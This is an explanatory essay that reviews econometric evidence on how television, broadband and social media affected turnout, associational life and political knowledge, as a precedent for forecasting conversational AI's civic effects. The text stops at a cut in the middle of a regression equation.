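# Forecasting AI's effect on civic participation from television, broadband and smartphones

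## Media rollouts as evidence about civic life

Television, broadband and mobile internet each reached some places years before others. Economists and political scientists have used these uneven rollouts to estimate how each medium affected civic participation, which means taking part in public life by voting, joining groups, volunteering, attending meetings, petitioning or protesting. Their estimates are the nearest precedent for conversational AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that answer and act on requests in ordinary language. Nobody can yet measure the long-run effect of these systems on democratic life.

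Turnout in American presidential elections, the share of eligible voters who cast a vote, fell in the decades after forecasters predicted that television would strengthen democracy. In *Television and Voter Turnout* (2006), the economist Matthew Gentzkow quotes several of these forecasts from the 1950s and early 1960s. One expected an "infinite broadening of the democratic process", another a "new direct and sensitive link between Washington and the people". Average turnout in the 1980s and 1990s was lower than in any decade since the 1920s. The return of Black voters to the polls in the South hid part of the decline, and outside the South turnout was lower than in any decade since the 1820s. Better counts of who was eligible remove a slight downward drift after 1972 but leave the sharp drop between 1960 and 1972 in place. Turnout fell even as states were removing legal barriers to registration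 and Americans were growing richer and better educated, which usually goes with more voting.

The sequence proves little by itself. In 1971, the Twenty-Sixth Amendment gave people aged 18 to 20 the right to vote, and they turn out at lower rates than older people. One historian whom Gentzkow cites attributes about a quarter of the drop in turnout between 1968 and 1972 to that change alone. Gentzkow's conclusion that television explains between a quarter and a half of the long decline depends on separating television's effect from the effects of everything else that changed in those decades.

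### What researchers count

Most of the evidence concerns three outcomes: turnout, associational life and political knowledge. Researchers give changes in turnout in percentage points, so a fall from 50% to 46% is a fall of 4 points. Gentzkow divides the votes cast for Congress by the number of people eligible to vote, because most Americans who do not vote have never registered. Dividing by registered voters would miss anyone whom a new medium had discouraged from registering.

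Associational life is membership and activity in clubs, unions, parties, neighbourhood groups and voluntary organisations. Election offices don't count it as they count votes, so researchers rely on surveys. For *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?* (2009), the economist Benjamin Olken surveyed more than 600 villages on the Indonesian island of Java. Surveyors asked the head of each hamlet to list every group, meeting and programme there, prompting him with twelve categories, and asked randomly chosen adults what they had taken part in over the previous three months. The average village had 179 groups, roughly one for every 15 adults, and the average adult had gone to about 11 meetings in those three months. Both counts are useful because a club can stay on a list while its attendance falls.

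Political knowledge is what people can correctly say about candidates, offices, policies and current events. For the 1952 National Election Study, interviewers spoke to 1,899 Americans of voting age before and after that year's election and asked whom they planned to vote for as senator, congressman and governor. Gentzkow scored an answer as correct only if the respondent named someone who was running. Before the election, 26% could name a House candidate. Interviewers asked only people who said they would vote, so the figure probably overstates the knowledge of the public as a whole.

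Participation is one part of democratic capacity, which is a society's ability to inform citizens, gather their views and turn them into decisions and accountability. A fall in participation does not always reduce that capacity. The villages that Olken studied were building roads with public money and held open meetings to plan the work and check the accounts. Each extra television channel that a village could receive was associated with about 3% lower attendance at those meetings. Yet the number of people who spoke did not change measurably, nor did the chance that somebody raised a problem of corruption. Engineers also estimated what each road had cost, and the gap between their figure and the official one was no larger in villages with better reception. Olken warns against reading too much into this, since broadcasts might affect village government by routes other than attendance. Still,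 his result is a good reason not to assume that lower attendance weakens accountability.

### Why users and non-users make a poor comparison

Comparing people who use a medium with people who don't can give a misleading estimate of its effects, because people choose their media and companies choose their customers. As Falck, Gold and Heblich (2014) explain in *E-lections*, a study of German municipalities, telephone companies build broadband first where residents will pay for it, and those residents tend to have higher incomes and more education. Such people vote more anyway, so in a raw comparison the effect of income and education on voting would look like an effect of broadband.

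The American television data have the same defect. Gentzkow compares 83 counties that had a station before 1945 with 1,823 that got their first in 1952 or later. The early counties averaged 60% urban and the late ones 26%. In the 1940 election, before television could have influenced anyone, turnout averaged 73% in the early counties and 55% in the late ones. Someone comparing the two groups in 1950 would have found more voting where there was more television and might have concluded that the forecasters were right.

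Nobody assigned television sets by lottery, so researchers rely on quasi-experiments, which use accidents of timing, geography or engineering in place of random assignment.

### Early places and late places

The basic method is difference-in-differences. Take an invented case. Turnout stands at 50% in two groups of counties. One group then gets a new medium and the other does not, and at the next election turnout looks like this:

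| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counties that got the medium early | 50 | 46 | −4 |
| Counties still without it | 50 | 49 | −1 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −3 |

Without the medium, the early counties would presumably have fallen one point, as the late counties did. They fell three points more than that, so the estimated effect of the medium is −3 points.

The 3-point fall in turnout is the effect of access to television, averaged over everybody in the early counties, including people who never bought a set. Suppose 60% of people took up television and the other 40% voted at the same rate as they would have without it. Then the 60% account for the whole fall, and the effect of use on them is −3 divided by 0.6, or −5 points. Two researchers could correctly report −3 and −5 for the same rollout. But the assumption that television didn't affect the other 40% is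 a strong one. If a local newspaper closes because its readers have bought televisions, people without televisions lose it too. If non-users' turnout had also fallen by one point, users' turnout would have fallen by only about 4.3 points, because 0.6 × 4.3 + 0.4 × 1 ≈ 3.

With many places and many years, researchers estimate the same thing with a regression:

$$Y_{it} = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta D_{it} + \gamma X_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

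Here $Y_{it}$ is the outcome, say turnout, in place $i$ and year $t$. The place effect $\alpha_i$ captures whatever does not change about a place, such as a long habit of voting, and the year effect $\delta_t$ captures whatever affects all places equally in a given year. $D_{it}$ equals 1 if place $i$ has the medium in year $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $\beta$ is the effect of access. $X_{it}$ holds other things that change over time, such as income or the closeness of the race, $\gamma$ measures their influence, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is what remains unexplained. Gentzkow replaces $D_{it}$ with the number of years since a county's first station opened, because he expects television's influence to build up slowly, and uses separate year effects for each region of the country.

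The year effects remove from the estimate anything that changes turnout equally in every county. If we leave out $X$ and the error, turnout in an early county changes by $(\delta_2 - \delta_1) + \beta$ after the medium arrives, because the place effect cancels. Turnout in a late county changes by $\delta_2 - \delta_1$ over the same period, so the difference between the two changes is $\beta$. If a dull national campaign had cut turnout by a further 10 points everywhere, the early counties would have ended at 36% and the late ones at 39%, and the estimate would still be −3.

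Subtracting the countrywide change is useful when the medium didn't cause that change. Average turnout in German municipalities fell by 8.4 points between the elections of 1995–1999 and those of 2004–2008, and broadband surely didn't cause all of that fall. But the subtraction also removes any countrywide change that the medium did cause. Suppose television led parties to replace door-knocking with national advertising, and this alone lowered turnout by one point in every county, with or without a station. In the invented example, television would then also have caused the late counties' one-point fall. Its true effect in the early counties would be −4 points, but the estimate would still be −3. A rollout study measures only how much more the medium changed the places that had it, which limits its use for forecasting the effects of chatbots that opened to whole countries at once.

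### The parallel-trends assumption

The estimate of −3 is correct only if turnout in the two groups of counties would have moved in parallel without the medium. This is called the parallel-trends assumption. The groups need not start at the same level, because the place effects account for differences in level. The assumption would fail if something else that affects turnout reached the early places first, such as a social change that began in big, rich cities in the mid-1940s and spread outward on roughly television's timetable.

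Researchers cannot observe how a county that got television early would have voted without it, so they rely on indirect evidence. They check whether voting in early and late counties followed similar trends before television arrived, and they look for reasons to think the timing was partly accidental. In the United States, two interruptions made it so. The government banned the building of new stations during the Second World War, and from September 1948 to April 1952 the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, issued no new licences while it worked out how to prevent interference between stations. Both interruptions widened the gaps between early and late markets, but they did not make the order random. The largest and richest markets still came first, and a market's population and income together explain 69% of the variation in the year its television began.

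Gentzkow therefore allowed turnout to follow a different path over time according to a county's population, income and 1940 turnout. As a placebo test, he then checked whether five other county characteristics, such as education and age, still predicted which counties had to wait until the freeze ended to get television, and found that they did not. He also compared rural counties with each other. Chicago's stations covered Cook County, with 4,726 people per square mile, and also Newton County, Indiana, with 27. Newton got television early only because it lay within about 100 miles of a big city, so he could compare it with equally rural counties that got it later. This check is imperfect because, among the least urban third of counties, demographic characteristics still modestly predicted when television arrived.

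The 1952 evidence on political knowledge is weaker than the evidence on turnout. It comes from a single survey year, so researchers cannot compare knowledge before and after television arrived or estimate fixed differences between places. The results therefore depend on the control variables and on the assumption that the licence freeze determined essentially by chance which places had television.

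### Mountains in the way

Broadcast reception is another source of accidental differences in media access. A village near a transmitter gets a good picture, but it is also near a city, which alone could change its civic life. Poor reception caused by a mountain is much closer to chance.

Olken turned this into a measurement for the whole of rural Indonesia, where private television began to spread beyond the capital in the early 1990s. For every subdistrict and every transmitter he ran an engineering model that predicts signal strength from the position, height and frequency of the antenna and from a map of the ground in between. He kept the strongest prediction for each channel. Then he ran the model again as though nothing stood between tower and village, which gives the "free-space" signal. With both numbers he estimated

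$$C_{sd} = \alpha_d + \gamma_1 S_{sd} + \gamma_2 F_{sd} + \theta X_{sd} + \lambda G_{sd} + \varepsilon_{sd}$$

where $C_{sd}$ is the number of channels that people can receive in subdistrict $s$ of district $d$, $\alpha_d$ is a constant for each district, $S_{sd}$ is the predicted signal, $F_{sd}$ is the free-space signal, $X_{sd}$ and $G_{sd}$ are social and geographic characteristics with coefficients $\theta$ and $\lambda$, and $\varepsilon_{sd}$ is the unexplained remainder. Because $F_{sd}$ already accounts for the distance and power of the transmitters, $\gamma_1$ reflects only what hills and the curve of the earth do to reception. He could then ask whether places with luckier terrain had fewer clubs.

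This comparison is valid only if the hills affect clubs solely through reception. Hills could also affect clubs by making it harder to visit the next village, so Olken controlled for elevation and compared only places within the same district. In Java, he also checked that villages with good and bad reception had been similar on a range of characteristics before private television arrived. In the Java survey, an extra television channel was associated with about seven more minutes of television a day and about seven more minutes of radio, because the same mountains block both signals. Olken does not try to separate the two, so his estimates are for broadcasting as a whole.

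### The length of a telephone wire

The German broadband study relies on where West Germany's state telephone monopoly placed its exchanges in the 1960s. The company built them wherever it could get a plot or a building, and the length of the wire from an exchange to a house did not affect telephone calls. Four decades later, that length mattered for DSL, which carries broadband over copper telephone wire, because the signal fades with distance. Beyond about 4,200 metres, the company could not offer DSL without burying new fibre at roughly 80,000 euros a kilometre. Villages beyond that distance had less broadband because of where the exchanges had been placed before the internet existed.

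Economists call such a thing an instrumental variable: it shifts access to a medium but affects the outcome only through that access. The estimate takes two steps. Leaving out the terms for election year and type of election, they are

$$\Delta \text{DSL}_i = a_1 + \pi\,\text{Far}_i + c_1 \Delta X_i + \nu_i$$

$$\Delta Y_i = a_2 + \beta\,\widehat{\Delta \text{DSL}}_i + c_2 \Delta X_i + \varepsilon_i$$

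In both equations, $\Delta$ is the change between the elections of the late 1990s and those of 2004–2008. $\text{DSL}_i$ is the share of households in municipality $i$ that could get broadband, $\text{Far}_i$ equals 1 if the municipality lies more than 4,200 metres from its exchange, and $Y_i$ is turnout. The terms $a_1$ and $a_2$ are constants, $X_i$ is a set of social and economic characteristics with coefficients $c_1$ and $c_2$, and $\nu_i$ and $\varepsilon_i$ are errors. The hat in the second equation means that the estimate uses only the part of broadband coverage that distance predicts, which excludes the part that depends on what residents were willing to pay.

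Falck and colleagues applied this to 3,333 small West German municipalities that had no exchange of their own, comparing only municipalities served by the same exchange. Coverage was about 14 percentage points lower beyond the 4,200-metre line. In their simplest version, $\beta$ was −3.35, meaning that going from no coverage to full coverage lowered turnout by 3.35 points. This implies that turnout fell by about 0.48 points less in the far municipalities than in the near ones. As in the invented example, dividing that difference by the gap in coverage, here 0.14, gives the size of the effect, roughly 3.4 points. The data show where households could buy broadband but not which households bought it, so this is an effect of access.

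When the same researchers ran the regression on the same municipalities without the instrument, they got about −0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With the instrument, their estimates ranged from −3.2 to −4.8, depending on how they drew the sample and measured distance. They attribute the gap to selection, because broadband went to places whose residents were likelier to vote. The regression without the instrument already compares changes rather than levels, so subtracting each place's starting point was not enough to remove this selection. Selection may not be the whole explanation, however. The telephone companies reported their own coverage, and errors in those reports would tend to push the estimate without the instrument towards zero. The instrument also measures the effect only in places where distance determined whether they got broadband, which means small municipalities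 at the edge of an exchange's area, and the effect may have differed in a city like Munich.

An instrument must change access enough to be useful, which researchers judge with an F-statistic. A common rule of thumb is that it should be at least 10. The German threshold has F-statistics between 140 and 263. In Olken's Java villages, the terrain model's F-statistic was 2.96, so he relied on villagers' own reports of reception there and kept the model for his larger national data.

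### When places adopt at different times

Most rollouts have more than two steps, and here the standard regression, with place and year effects, can go wrong even if trends are parallel. *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, 2018) shows this with an example of two groups and three periods. The early group gets the treatment in period 2 and the late group in period 3. The treatment raises the outcome by 1 in each group when it first arrives, and by period 3 its effect in the early group has grown to 4. All three effects are positive and their average is 2, but the regression estimates an effect of −½.

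The regression averages two comparisons. Between periods 1 and 2, it compares the early group with the late group, which is still untreated, and correctly estimates an effect of 1. Between periods 2 and 3, it compares the newly treated late group with the early group, which was already treated. The late group gains 1 while the early group gains 3, because the effect on the early group is still growing. This comparison therefore gives 1 − 3 = −2, and the average of 1 and −2 is −½. The estimate is negative because the regression subtracts the growth in the early group's effect. If the effect had stayed at 1 throughout, the regression would have correctly estimated 1.

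Media effects might grow over time, because people buy television sets over several years and their knowledge of their congressman fades slowly. Gentzkow allows for steady growth by counting the years since the first station arrived, so he avoids the crudest error of treating the effect as constant. But he still assumes in his main regressions that each year of television changes turnout by the same amount in every county.

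De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille also reanalyzed a study by Gentzkow and two co-authors of newspapers and turnout in American presidential elections from 1868 to 1928. The original regression, which relates changes in turnout to changes in the number of newspapers, gives +0.26 points for each additional newspaper. The place-and-year regression gives −0.11, which is not distinguishable from zero. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille's own method, which compares counties where the number of newspapers changed with counties where it stayed the same, gives +0.43. In the original regression, 46% of the county-by-election effects carry negative weights. A later survey, *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021), adds that this regression gives more weight to early elections and little or negative weight to late ones, which would distort the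 estimate if newspapers mattered less over time, perhaps because radio had arrived. The difference between 0.26 and 0.43 is significant at the 10% level, but *Adapting to Misspecification* (2023) notes that it is not significant at the 5% level.

### How well such studies hold up

In *Causal Panel Analysis under Parallel Trends*, Chiu, Lan and colleagues (2026) examined how common this error is in practice. They found 64 articles published from 2017 to 2023 in three leading political science journals that used the place-and-year regression for a treatment that is either on or off. They reproduced the main result of 49, then re-estimated each one with newer methods that never use an already treated place as a comparison.

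The findings mostly kept their direction when reanalyzed. With the one new method that Chiu and colleagues could apply to all 49 studies, every estimate kept its original sign, and the typical estimate was almost exactly as large as before. Individual estimates ranged from a quarter of the published figure to more than double it. The new estimates were also less precise, with a typical standard error 8% larger and some nearly three times as large. This raised the number of studies whose effect could not be distinguished from zero from one to twelve. Many of the published results had only just met the conventional threshold for significance, which Chiu and colleagues take as a possible sign that journals had passed over weaker ones.

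Violations of parallel trends were the greater worry. In at least six of the 49 studies, the treated and untreated places were clearly diverging before the treatment began. Chiu and colleagues tested how the 42 studies with enough earlier periods would hold up if the trends also diverged slightly afterwards. They let the discrepancy shift from one period to the next by up to half the largest shift seen before the treatment. Under that fairly mild allowance, only eight of the 42 could still rule out an effect of zero. Chiu and colleagues note that the other 34 are not necessarily wrong. Those studies' data are too thin to distinguish a modest effect from a modest drift.

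The findings of Chiu and colleagues are a warning for anyone who wants to use media studies in a forecast, since most media effects on turnout are modest too. The warning does not fully apply, though. They left out treatments that come in degrees, such as years of television or the share of households with broadband. Their main advice is to look for a shock that makes the timing of a treatment close to random, and the television licence freeze and the 4,200-metre limit on broadband over copper wire are closer to that than most of what political scientists have to work with.

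## New media and what people know about politics

By 1950, the average American household with a television watched it for about four and a half hours a day. In many markets, the share of households with a set rose from nothing to about 70% in roughly five years. Some of the viewing time came from radio, which households had listened to for about four hours a day since 1930 but for little more than two by 1955. Gentzkow argues that this displacement, the shift of time and attention from older activities and sources to a new one, plausibly links television to lower turnout. People switched from sources that carried a good deal of political news to one that carried little, so they knew less about the candidates and had less reason to vote.

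Early television carried very little news. Until 1963 the evening bulletins on the NBC and CBS networks lasted fifteen minutes, and the full text of one from the 1950s would have filled three columns of the *New York Times* front page. Local stations usually scheduled half an hour of news, including twenty minutes of sports and weather. In 1950 and 1955, network radio had about seven times as much regular news as network television. The shortage was worst for local races, because one station's signal could cover many congressional districts. In Roper polls between 1952 and 1972, about twice as many people named television as named newspapers as their most important source on national elections, but newspapers were ahead for local elections.

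### The 1952 election survey

If displacement was the mechanism, television should have cost people most of all their knowledge of House races. Gentzkow tested this with the 1952 National Election Study. The licence freeze had ended only that spring, so accident accounted for more of the difference between places with and without television than it would in any later election. For each question he estimated a probit regression, which relates a yes-or-no outcome to a set of characteristics:

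$$\Pr(Y_{jc}=1) = \Phi(\alpha + \beta\,TV_c + \gamma X_j + \lambda Z_c)$$

$Y_{jc}$ equals 1 if person $j$ in county $c$ did the activity being measured, such as reading about the campaign in a newspaper or naming a real candidate. $TV_c$ equals 1 if the county had television. $X_j$ contains personal characteristics such as age, education, income and party, and $Z_c$ contains county characteristics such as population, income, density and region. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are coefficients. Gentzkow converts $\beta$ into a difference in probability, which the table gives in percentage points.

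| | Share of all respondents | Difference in counties with television |
|---|---|---|
| Read about the campaign in a newspaper | 79% | −11 |
| Heard about it on the radio | 70% | −28 |
| Watched a programme about it | 51% | +45 |
| Named a House candidate before the election | 26% | −25 |
| Named a Senate candidate before | 28% | +9 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Named a candidate for governor before | 27% | +4 (not distinguishable from zero) |
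| Named a House candidate after the election | 49% | −34 |
| Named a Senate candidate after | 66% | −24 |
| Named a candidate for governor after | 76% | −11 (not distinguishable from zero) |

The losses are largest for House races, which concern one district rather than a whole state and got the least television coverage. The results from before the election do not fit the argument quite as well, because people in television counties named Senate and governor candidates about as well as anyone else, and Gentzkow says one might have expected some loss there too.

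The House estimates are also imprecise. The standard error on the 25-point fall is about 12 points, so the data fit anything from a fall of 2 points to a fall of 47. Although only 26% of people could answer, a 25-point fall does not mean that almost nobody in television counties could name a candidate, because people there had more education and higher incomes, and the regression compares them with similar people elsewhere. The scoring probably also missed some loyal party voters who knew the name but answered with only the party.

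With only one survey year, other differences between places with and without television could affect Gentzkow's finding. The places that got television first were richer and better educated, so their residents ought to have known more, and any bias from this would have hidden a loss of knowledge. Big cities are a more serious worry, because a metropolitan newspaper has many House races to cover and its readers may never have known their own candidates well. Gentzkow controls for population, density and urbanisation, but without an earlier survey he cannot rule this out.

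Gentzkow also compared television markets by the number of congressional districts they contain. The more districts a market has, the less time a station can give to each race, so television should have reduced knowledge of House candidates more in markets with many districts. He found no detectable difference. The estimate was slightly positive before the election and slightly negative after it, and in both cases smaller than its standard error. The regressions on naming a House candidate used only 653 people before the election and 1,011 after it, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. The same test on turnout, which used thousands of counties, did find the difference he predicted.

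### Eight months without a newspaper

A strike by delivery drivers left Pittsburgh without a major local newspaper from 18 May 1992 to 18 January 1993, and so throughout the general election campaign. In *Newspapers and Political Awareness*, Mondak (1995) used telephone interviews from the weeks after the election to compare 635 voters in the counties around Pittsburgh and Cleveland, two similar cities whose counties had voted almost identically for president.

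The survey included 17 factual questions about current events, the campaign and the presidential candidates' policies. Cleveland's voters did not score higher than Pittsburgh's by a statistically significant margin on any of them. The Cleveland *Plain Dealer* had run a daily series on the candidates' positions, and Mondak drew five of his six policy questions from it. Even so, Cleveland's voters scored higher on only three of the six. Some better-informed people in Pittsburgh had turned to national newspapers and magazines, but the result was the same after Mondak controlled for that.

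Mondak also asked people to rate how much they had known about the candidates for each office, from 0 (nothing) to 3 (a great deal). For the House, the average was 1.97 in Cleveland and 1.72 in Pittsburgh. For the Senate there was no real difference, and for the presidency Pittsburgh's voters rated themselves slightly higher. Mondak argues that broadcasters and the national press substituted well for the missing newspapers on the Senate and presidential races, but nothing replaced them on the House races.

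Gentzkow cites Mondak's Pittsburgh study as perhaps the most compelling evidence that newspapers matter more than television for local politics, and says that voters there reported knowing less about the House candidates and issues. They did, but the evidence is a single self-rating, and none of the 17 factual questions concerned a House race. Mondak therefore did not measure the kind of knowledge that Gentzkow found missing in 1952. On national politics, Mondak's finding contradicts the idea that people need a newspaper to stay informed, and he concludes that television "is not the culprit". But television news in 1992 was much more extensive than the fifteen-minute bulletins of 1952, so we cannot infer from his result what the first viewers lost.

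Newspapers have since become a weaker source on local politics. Peterson (2019), in *Not Dead Yet*, linked local newspaper coverage to large surveys and found that its effect on whether people know about their member of Congress was a third to a half as large as earlier research had estimated. People therefore have less political knowledge to lose if a new medium displaces newspapers today than they did when television arrived.

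### More channels and wider gaps

Average political knowledge in the United States hardly changed as cable television and then the internet multiplied the supply of news. The political scientist Markus Prior argues in *News vs. Entertainment* (2005) that, behind this steady average, the gap in knowledge grew between people who like news and people who would rather watch something else.

His argument starts with the 1960s and 1970s, when people first decided to watch television and then picked the least bad programme available. In one survey from the early 1970s, 40% said they had watched programmes because the set was already on that channel or because somebody else wanted to see them. At the dinner hour the three networks all showed news, and together they drew almost 90% of the audience, so many viewers with little interest in politics learned something about it. Cable let these viewers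 watch a film instead, and let people who enjoyed politics watch it all evening. The internet gave both groups still more choice.

Prior's view of broadcast television is more favourable than Gentzkow's, but both can be right. Gentzkow describes voters who lost track of local candidates when television news was brief, while Prior describes national news in a later period, when bulletins were longer and had little competition.

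To test the argument, Prior surveyed 2,358 randomly selected Americans in early 2002 and interviewed 1,650 of them again in April 2003. He showed them ten kinds of programme, including comedy, sports, soap operas and news, and asked them to choose their four favourites in order and mark any they disliked. He scored each person's preference for entertainment, $E$, from 0 for those who put news first to 5 for those who disliked it. Half the sample neither ranked news nor disliked it, and scored 4. About 81% had cable or satellite television, 38% used the internet on a home computer, and 33% had both. Leaving out the constant and the other control variables, his estimate of the number of correct answers in 2003 to a 15-question quiz is

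$$K_{2003} = 0.43\,C + 0.66\,N + 0.03\,E - 0.23\,(E \times C) - 0.22\,(E \times N) + 0.93\,K_{2002}$$

where $C$ equals 1 for people with cable, $N$ equals 1 for people with home internet, and $K_{2002}$ is their score on a different quiz a year earlier. For people with neither medium, liking entertainment made almost no difference to knowledge. For people with both, each step up the scale cost about 0.42 of a question, or 2.1 questions between the two ends. Prior puts that gap at 27%, against about 9% between the most and least educated respondents.

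The same coefficients give the estimated effect of having both media rather than neither, which is $1.09 - 0.45E$:

| Where the person ranked news | Share of sample | Effect of having both media, in correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | +1.1 |
| Second | 11% | +0.6 |
| Third | 14% | +0.2 |
| Fourth | 17% | −0.3 |
| Unranked | 50% | −0.7 |
| Disliked | 3% | −1.2 |

Weighting each effect by its share of the sample gives an average loss of about 0.3 of a question. The coefficients have wide margins of error, so the true average may well be zero. The difference between the rows is much clearer, and it also appeared in voting. By Prior's estimate, having both media raised the probability of voting from about 0.65 to 0.82 among people who put news in their top three, and lowered it from about 0.69 to 0.64 among those who were indifferent to news or disliked it.

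Prior's respondents chose whether to pay for cable, and most Americans had been able to get it for years, so he did not observe how people's knowledge changed as cable arrived. If news enthusiasts with cable were already learning faster for some other reason, the regression would wrongly attribute this to cable. Prior replies that he controls for what people knew in 2002, and that the pattern was already there in surveys from 1996 and 2000, although the share of Americans with both cable and internet rose from 15% to 53% in between. If only people with strong tastes had been buying cable, the pattern should have faded as everyone else joined them. But those older surveys had no good measure of taste, so for 1996 he compared how often people watched the news with how often they watched *Jeopardy*, *Wheel of Fortune* and *Dr Quinn, Medicine Woman*. With that measure, the gap in knowledge widened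 with cable but not with the internet.

### Other countries and faster connections

If more media choice widens gaps in political knowledge, those gaps should have grown wherever the internet spread. In *Increased Media Choice and Political Knowledge Gaps*, Haugsgjerd, Hesstvedt and Karlsen (2021) tested this in 18 established democracies between 1996 and 2015, when the share of people who used the internet daily rose from 7% to more than 80%. Their main measure of knowledge came from election surveys that asked people to place their country's parties on a left-right scale, with higher scores for answers closer to those of experts. For each country and election, they then calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Here, a coefficient of 0 means that everyone knows the same amount.

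Inequality in political knowledge did not rise with time, internet use or broadband in the 18 countries overall. It fell in France and Germany, where the least informed fifth caught up somewhat. In Norway, where the surveys also asked about interest in politics, interest predicted knowledge no better in 2017 than in 1997. The clearest exception was the United States, where inequality started high and kept rising because the least informed fifth came to know less. But a second measure, based on factual questions, showed no widening gap between more and less educated Americans.

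The test may miss changes in what people know, because they may learn at school which party is on the left and remember it for life, even if they stop following the news. Haugsgjerd and colleagues therefore used the factual questions as a check, but each survey had only three. They also think that Prior's account overstates how freely people choose their media. Most people use a handful of familiar outlets, and social media feeds show news to users who did not ask for it. Prior's finding may therefore describe the United States, with its commercial media, better than it describes other democracies, but Haugsgjerd and colleagues looked for a link with the strength of public broadcasters and found none.

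More media choice need not reduce anyone's political knowledge if people spend more total time with media. Prior's argument assumes that an hour of entertainment replaces an hour of something else. Lelkes (2020), in *A Bigger Pie*, tested the alternative by linking local internet speeds to survey answers. In places with faster internet, people searched for more political information, read and watched more news, and knew more about politics, but they may not have voted more. His result suggests that broadband differed from early television because people could add it to their day without giving up the news.

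Even so, more news in total may mean less attention to local politics. *Get Information or Get in Formation* (2020) uses the gradual spread of broadband across congressional districts to study voting over four American election cycles. As broadband coverage grew, fewer voters split their ballots between the parties, and sitting members of Congress lost some of their advantage. This is how voters would behave if they judged House candidates mainly by national party, and it resembles the displacement of local information that Gentzkow describes.

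More coverage can also widen gaps in political knowledge without anyone losing knowledge. *Citizens, Knowledge, and the Information Environment* (2006) found that more information in the media raised everyone's knowledge, but that educated people learned disproportionately more from newspaper coverage. In Prior's estimates, by contrast, the people at the bottom did lose knowledge.

### Paying people to leave Facebook

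Researchers can assign social media use at random by paying people to stop, which nobody could do with television. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid users to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections and compared them with similar users who kept their accounts. Those who deactivated spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news, but were less polarised and somewhat happier.

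The effect on knowledge is contrary to the television findings. Americans who took up television gave up better sources of news, but people who left Facebook did not spend their free time on newspapers, so they lost the news their feed had given them. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* repeated the experiment during the 2022 French presidential election and found the same result. A larger group of researchers, including Hunt Allcott, ran a six-week version with Facebook and Instagram users before the 2020 American election and found weaker evidence. Leaving Facebook did not detectably change users' overall index of knowledge, although it seemed to reduce their knowledge of general news.

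Social media feeds can also spread falsehoods, so people who learn about politics from them may not be better informed overall. According to the literature review in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, panel data from 2016 showed no clear relation between Facebook use and false political beliefs among American adults, and experiments have given mixed results.

Unlike the rollout studies, these experiments measure only what happens to one person who leaves Facebook while everyone else stays. If Facebook had already taken readers and advertisers from a town's newspaper, four weeks without Facebook would not bring the newspaper back, and the person who left would look worse informed than someone in a town that had never had Facebook. The experiments are good evidence that people learn some news from Facebook, but they do not show whether its arrival left the public better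 informed.

### Paying people to follow creators

Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, instead paid people to watch more. They recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. From August to December 2024, they encouraged some of them to follow five creators, independent video makers with an audience on these platforms. Depending on the group, the creators made mostly political videos, mostly non-political videos with an occasional political one, or videos with almost no politics. The political content leaned progressive. A control group received no encouragement.

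Simply recommending creators had little effect, so the main results come from people whom Chmel and colleagues paid to watch closely. Every two weeks, these participants could earn $20 for correctly answering a quiz about the creators' non-political videos, up to a total of $180. They watched an average of 11 to 15 videos from each creator and spent about 10% more time on social media than the control group.

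All three groups knew more about politics than the control group, both just before the election and in January 2025. The gain was largest among people who followed political creators, but people who followed creators with almost no political content also learned something. Chmel and colleagues found no sign that the political make-up of the rest of these people's feeds had changed, so the most likely explanation is that they saw more political news because they spent more time on the platforms during a campaign. Prior thought cable had ended this kind of accidental learning because entertainment drew people away from the news, but here the entertainment came with news mixed in.

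The experiment does not show whether the gains were equal. Its participants were young, already used these platforms and were mostly open to following new accounts. People who would never have joined the study may learn nothing from a feed. Participants were also paid, unlike ordinary users, although many kept watching the political creators after the payments stopped.

Although participants learned more, Chmel and colleagues found no effect on voter registration, turnout, protest or various other political activities. People who followed progressive creators moved towards the Democrats in their opinions and were more likely to say that they had voted for Kamala Harris, so the videos could persuade viewers without mobilising them. Turnout in 2024 was the second highest since the 1960s, which may partly explain why the videos did not increase it, since fewer people remained who could be persuaded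 to vote.

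## Television and voter turnout

If early television left Americans knowing less about their House candidates, it should have reduced turnout most in midterm elections, which fill only congressional, state and local offices. Gentzkow tested this with election returns from 3,081 counties and found that each year of television lowered turnout about three times as much in midterms as in presidential years.

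### Three waves of counties

Commercial television began in the United States on 1 July 1941, but Americans had fewer than 20,000 sets in use until the war ended. The FCC issued more than 100 licences between 1946 and 1948, enough to bring a signal to half the population by 1950. Because of a wartime ban and a licence freeze, counties got television in three waves. The first wave got a station before 1945, the second between 1945 and 1951 (mostly in 1948 and 1949), and the third in 1952 or later.

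Television signals cross county lines, so Gentzkow had to work out which counties each station reached. He used a modern map that assigns every county to the city whose stations its residents watch most, and checked parts of it against coverage maps from the 1960s. He left out 13 of the 205 markets because their first station opened in 1960 or later, when many residents were already watching stations in neighboring markets. These 13 markets held 0.7% of the population, and including them makes the estimated effect somewhat smaller.

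If television lowers turnout, turnout in the first two waves of counties should have fallen relative to the third until 1952, and the gap should then have stopped growing. The data fit this pattern when a full set of control variables is included. The first wave lost 0.40 points a year relative to the third between 1944 and 1950, and nothing measurable from 1952 onwards. The second wave lost 0.11 points a year until 1950 and almost nothing afterwards. For an unrelated decline in city voting to explain this, it would have had to stop just as the last counties got their stations. However, the pattern depends partly on the controls. Without them, the first wave kept losing 0.31 points a year after 1952, and the second 0.14.

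### The yearly effect

The main regression uses the year in which each county got television:

$$Y_{it} = \alpha_i + \delta_{rt} + \beta_1 (T_{it} \times \text{Off}_t) + \beta_2 (T_{it} \times \text{Pres}_t) + \gamma X_{it} + \sum_{k=1}^{4} t^k\,\theta_k Z_i + \varepsilon_{it}$$

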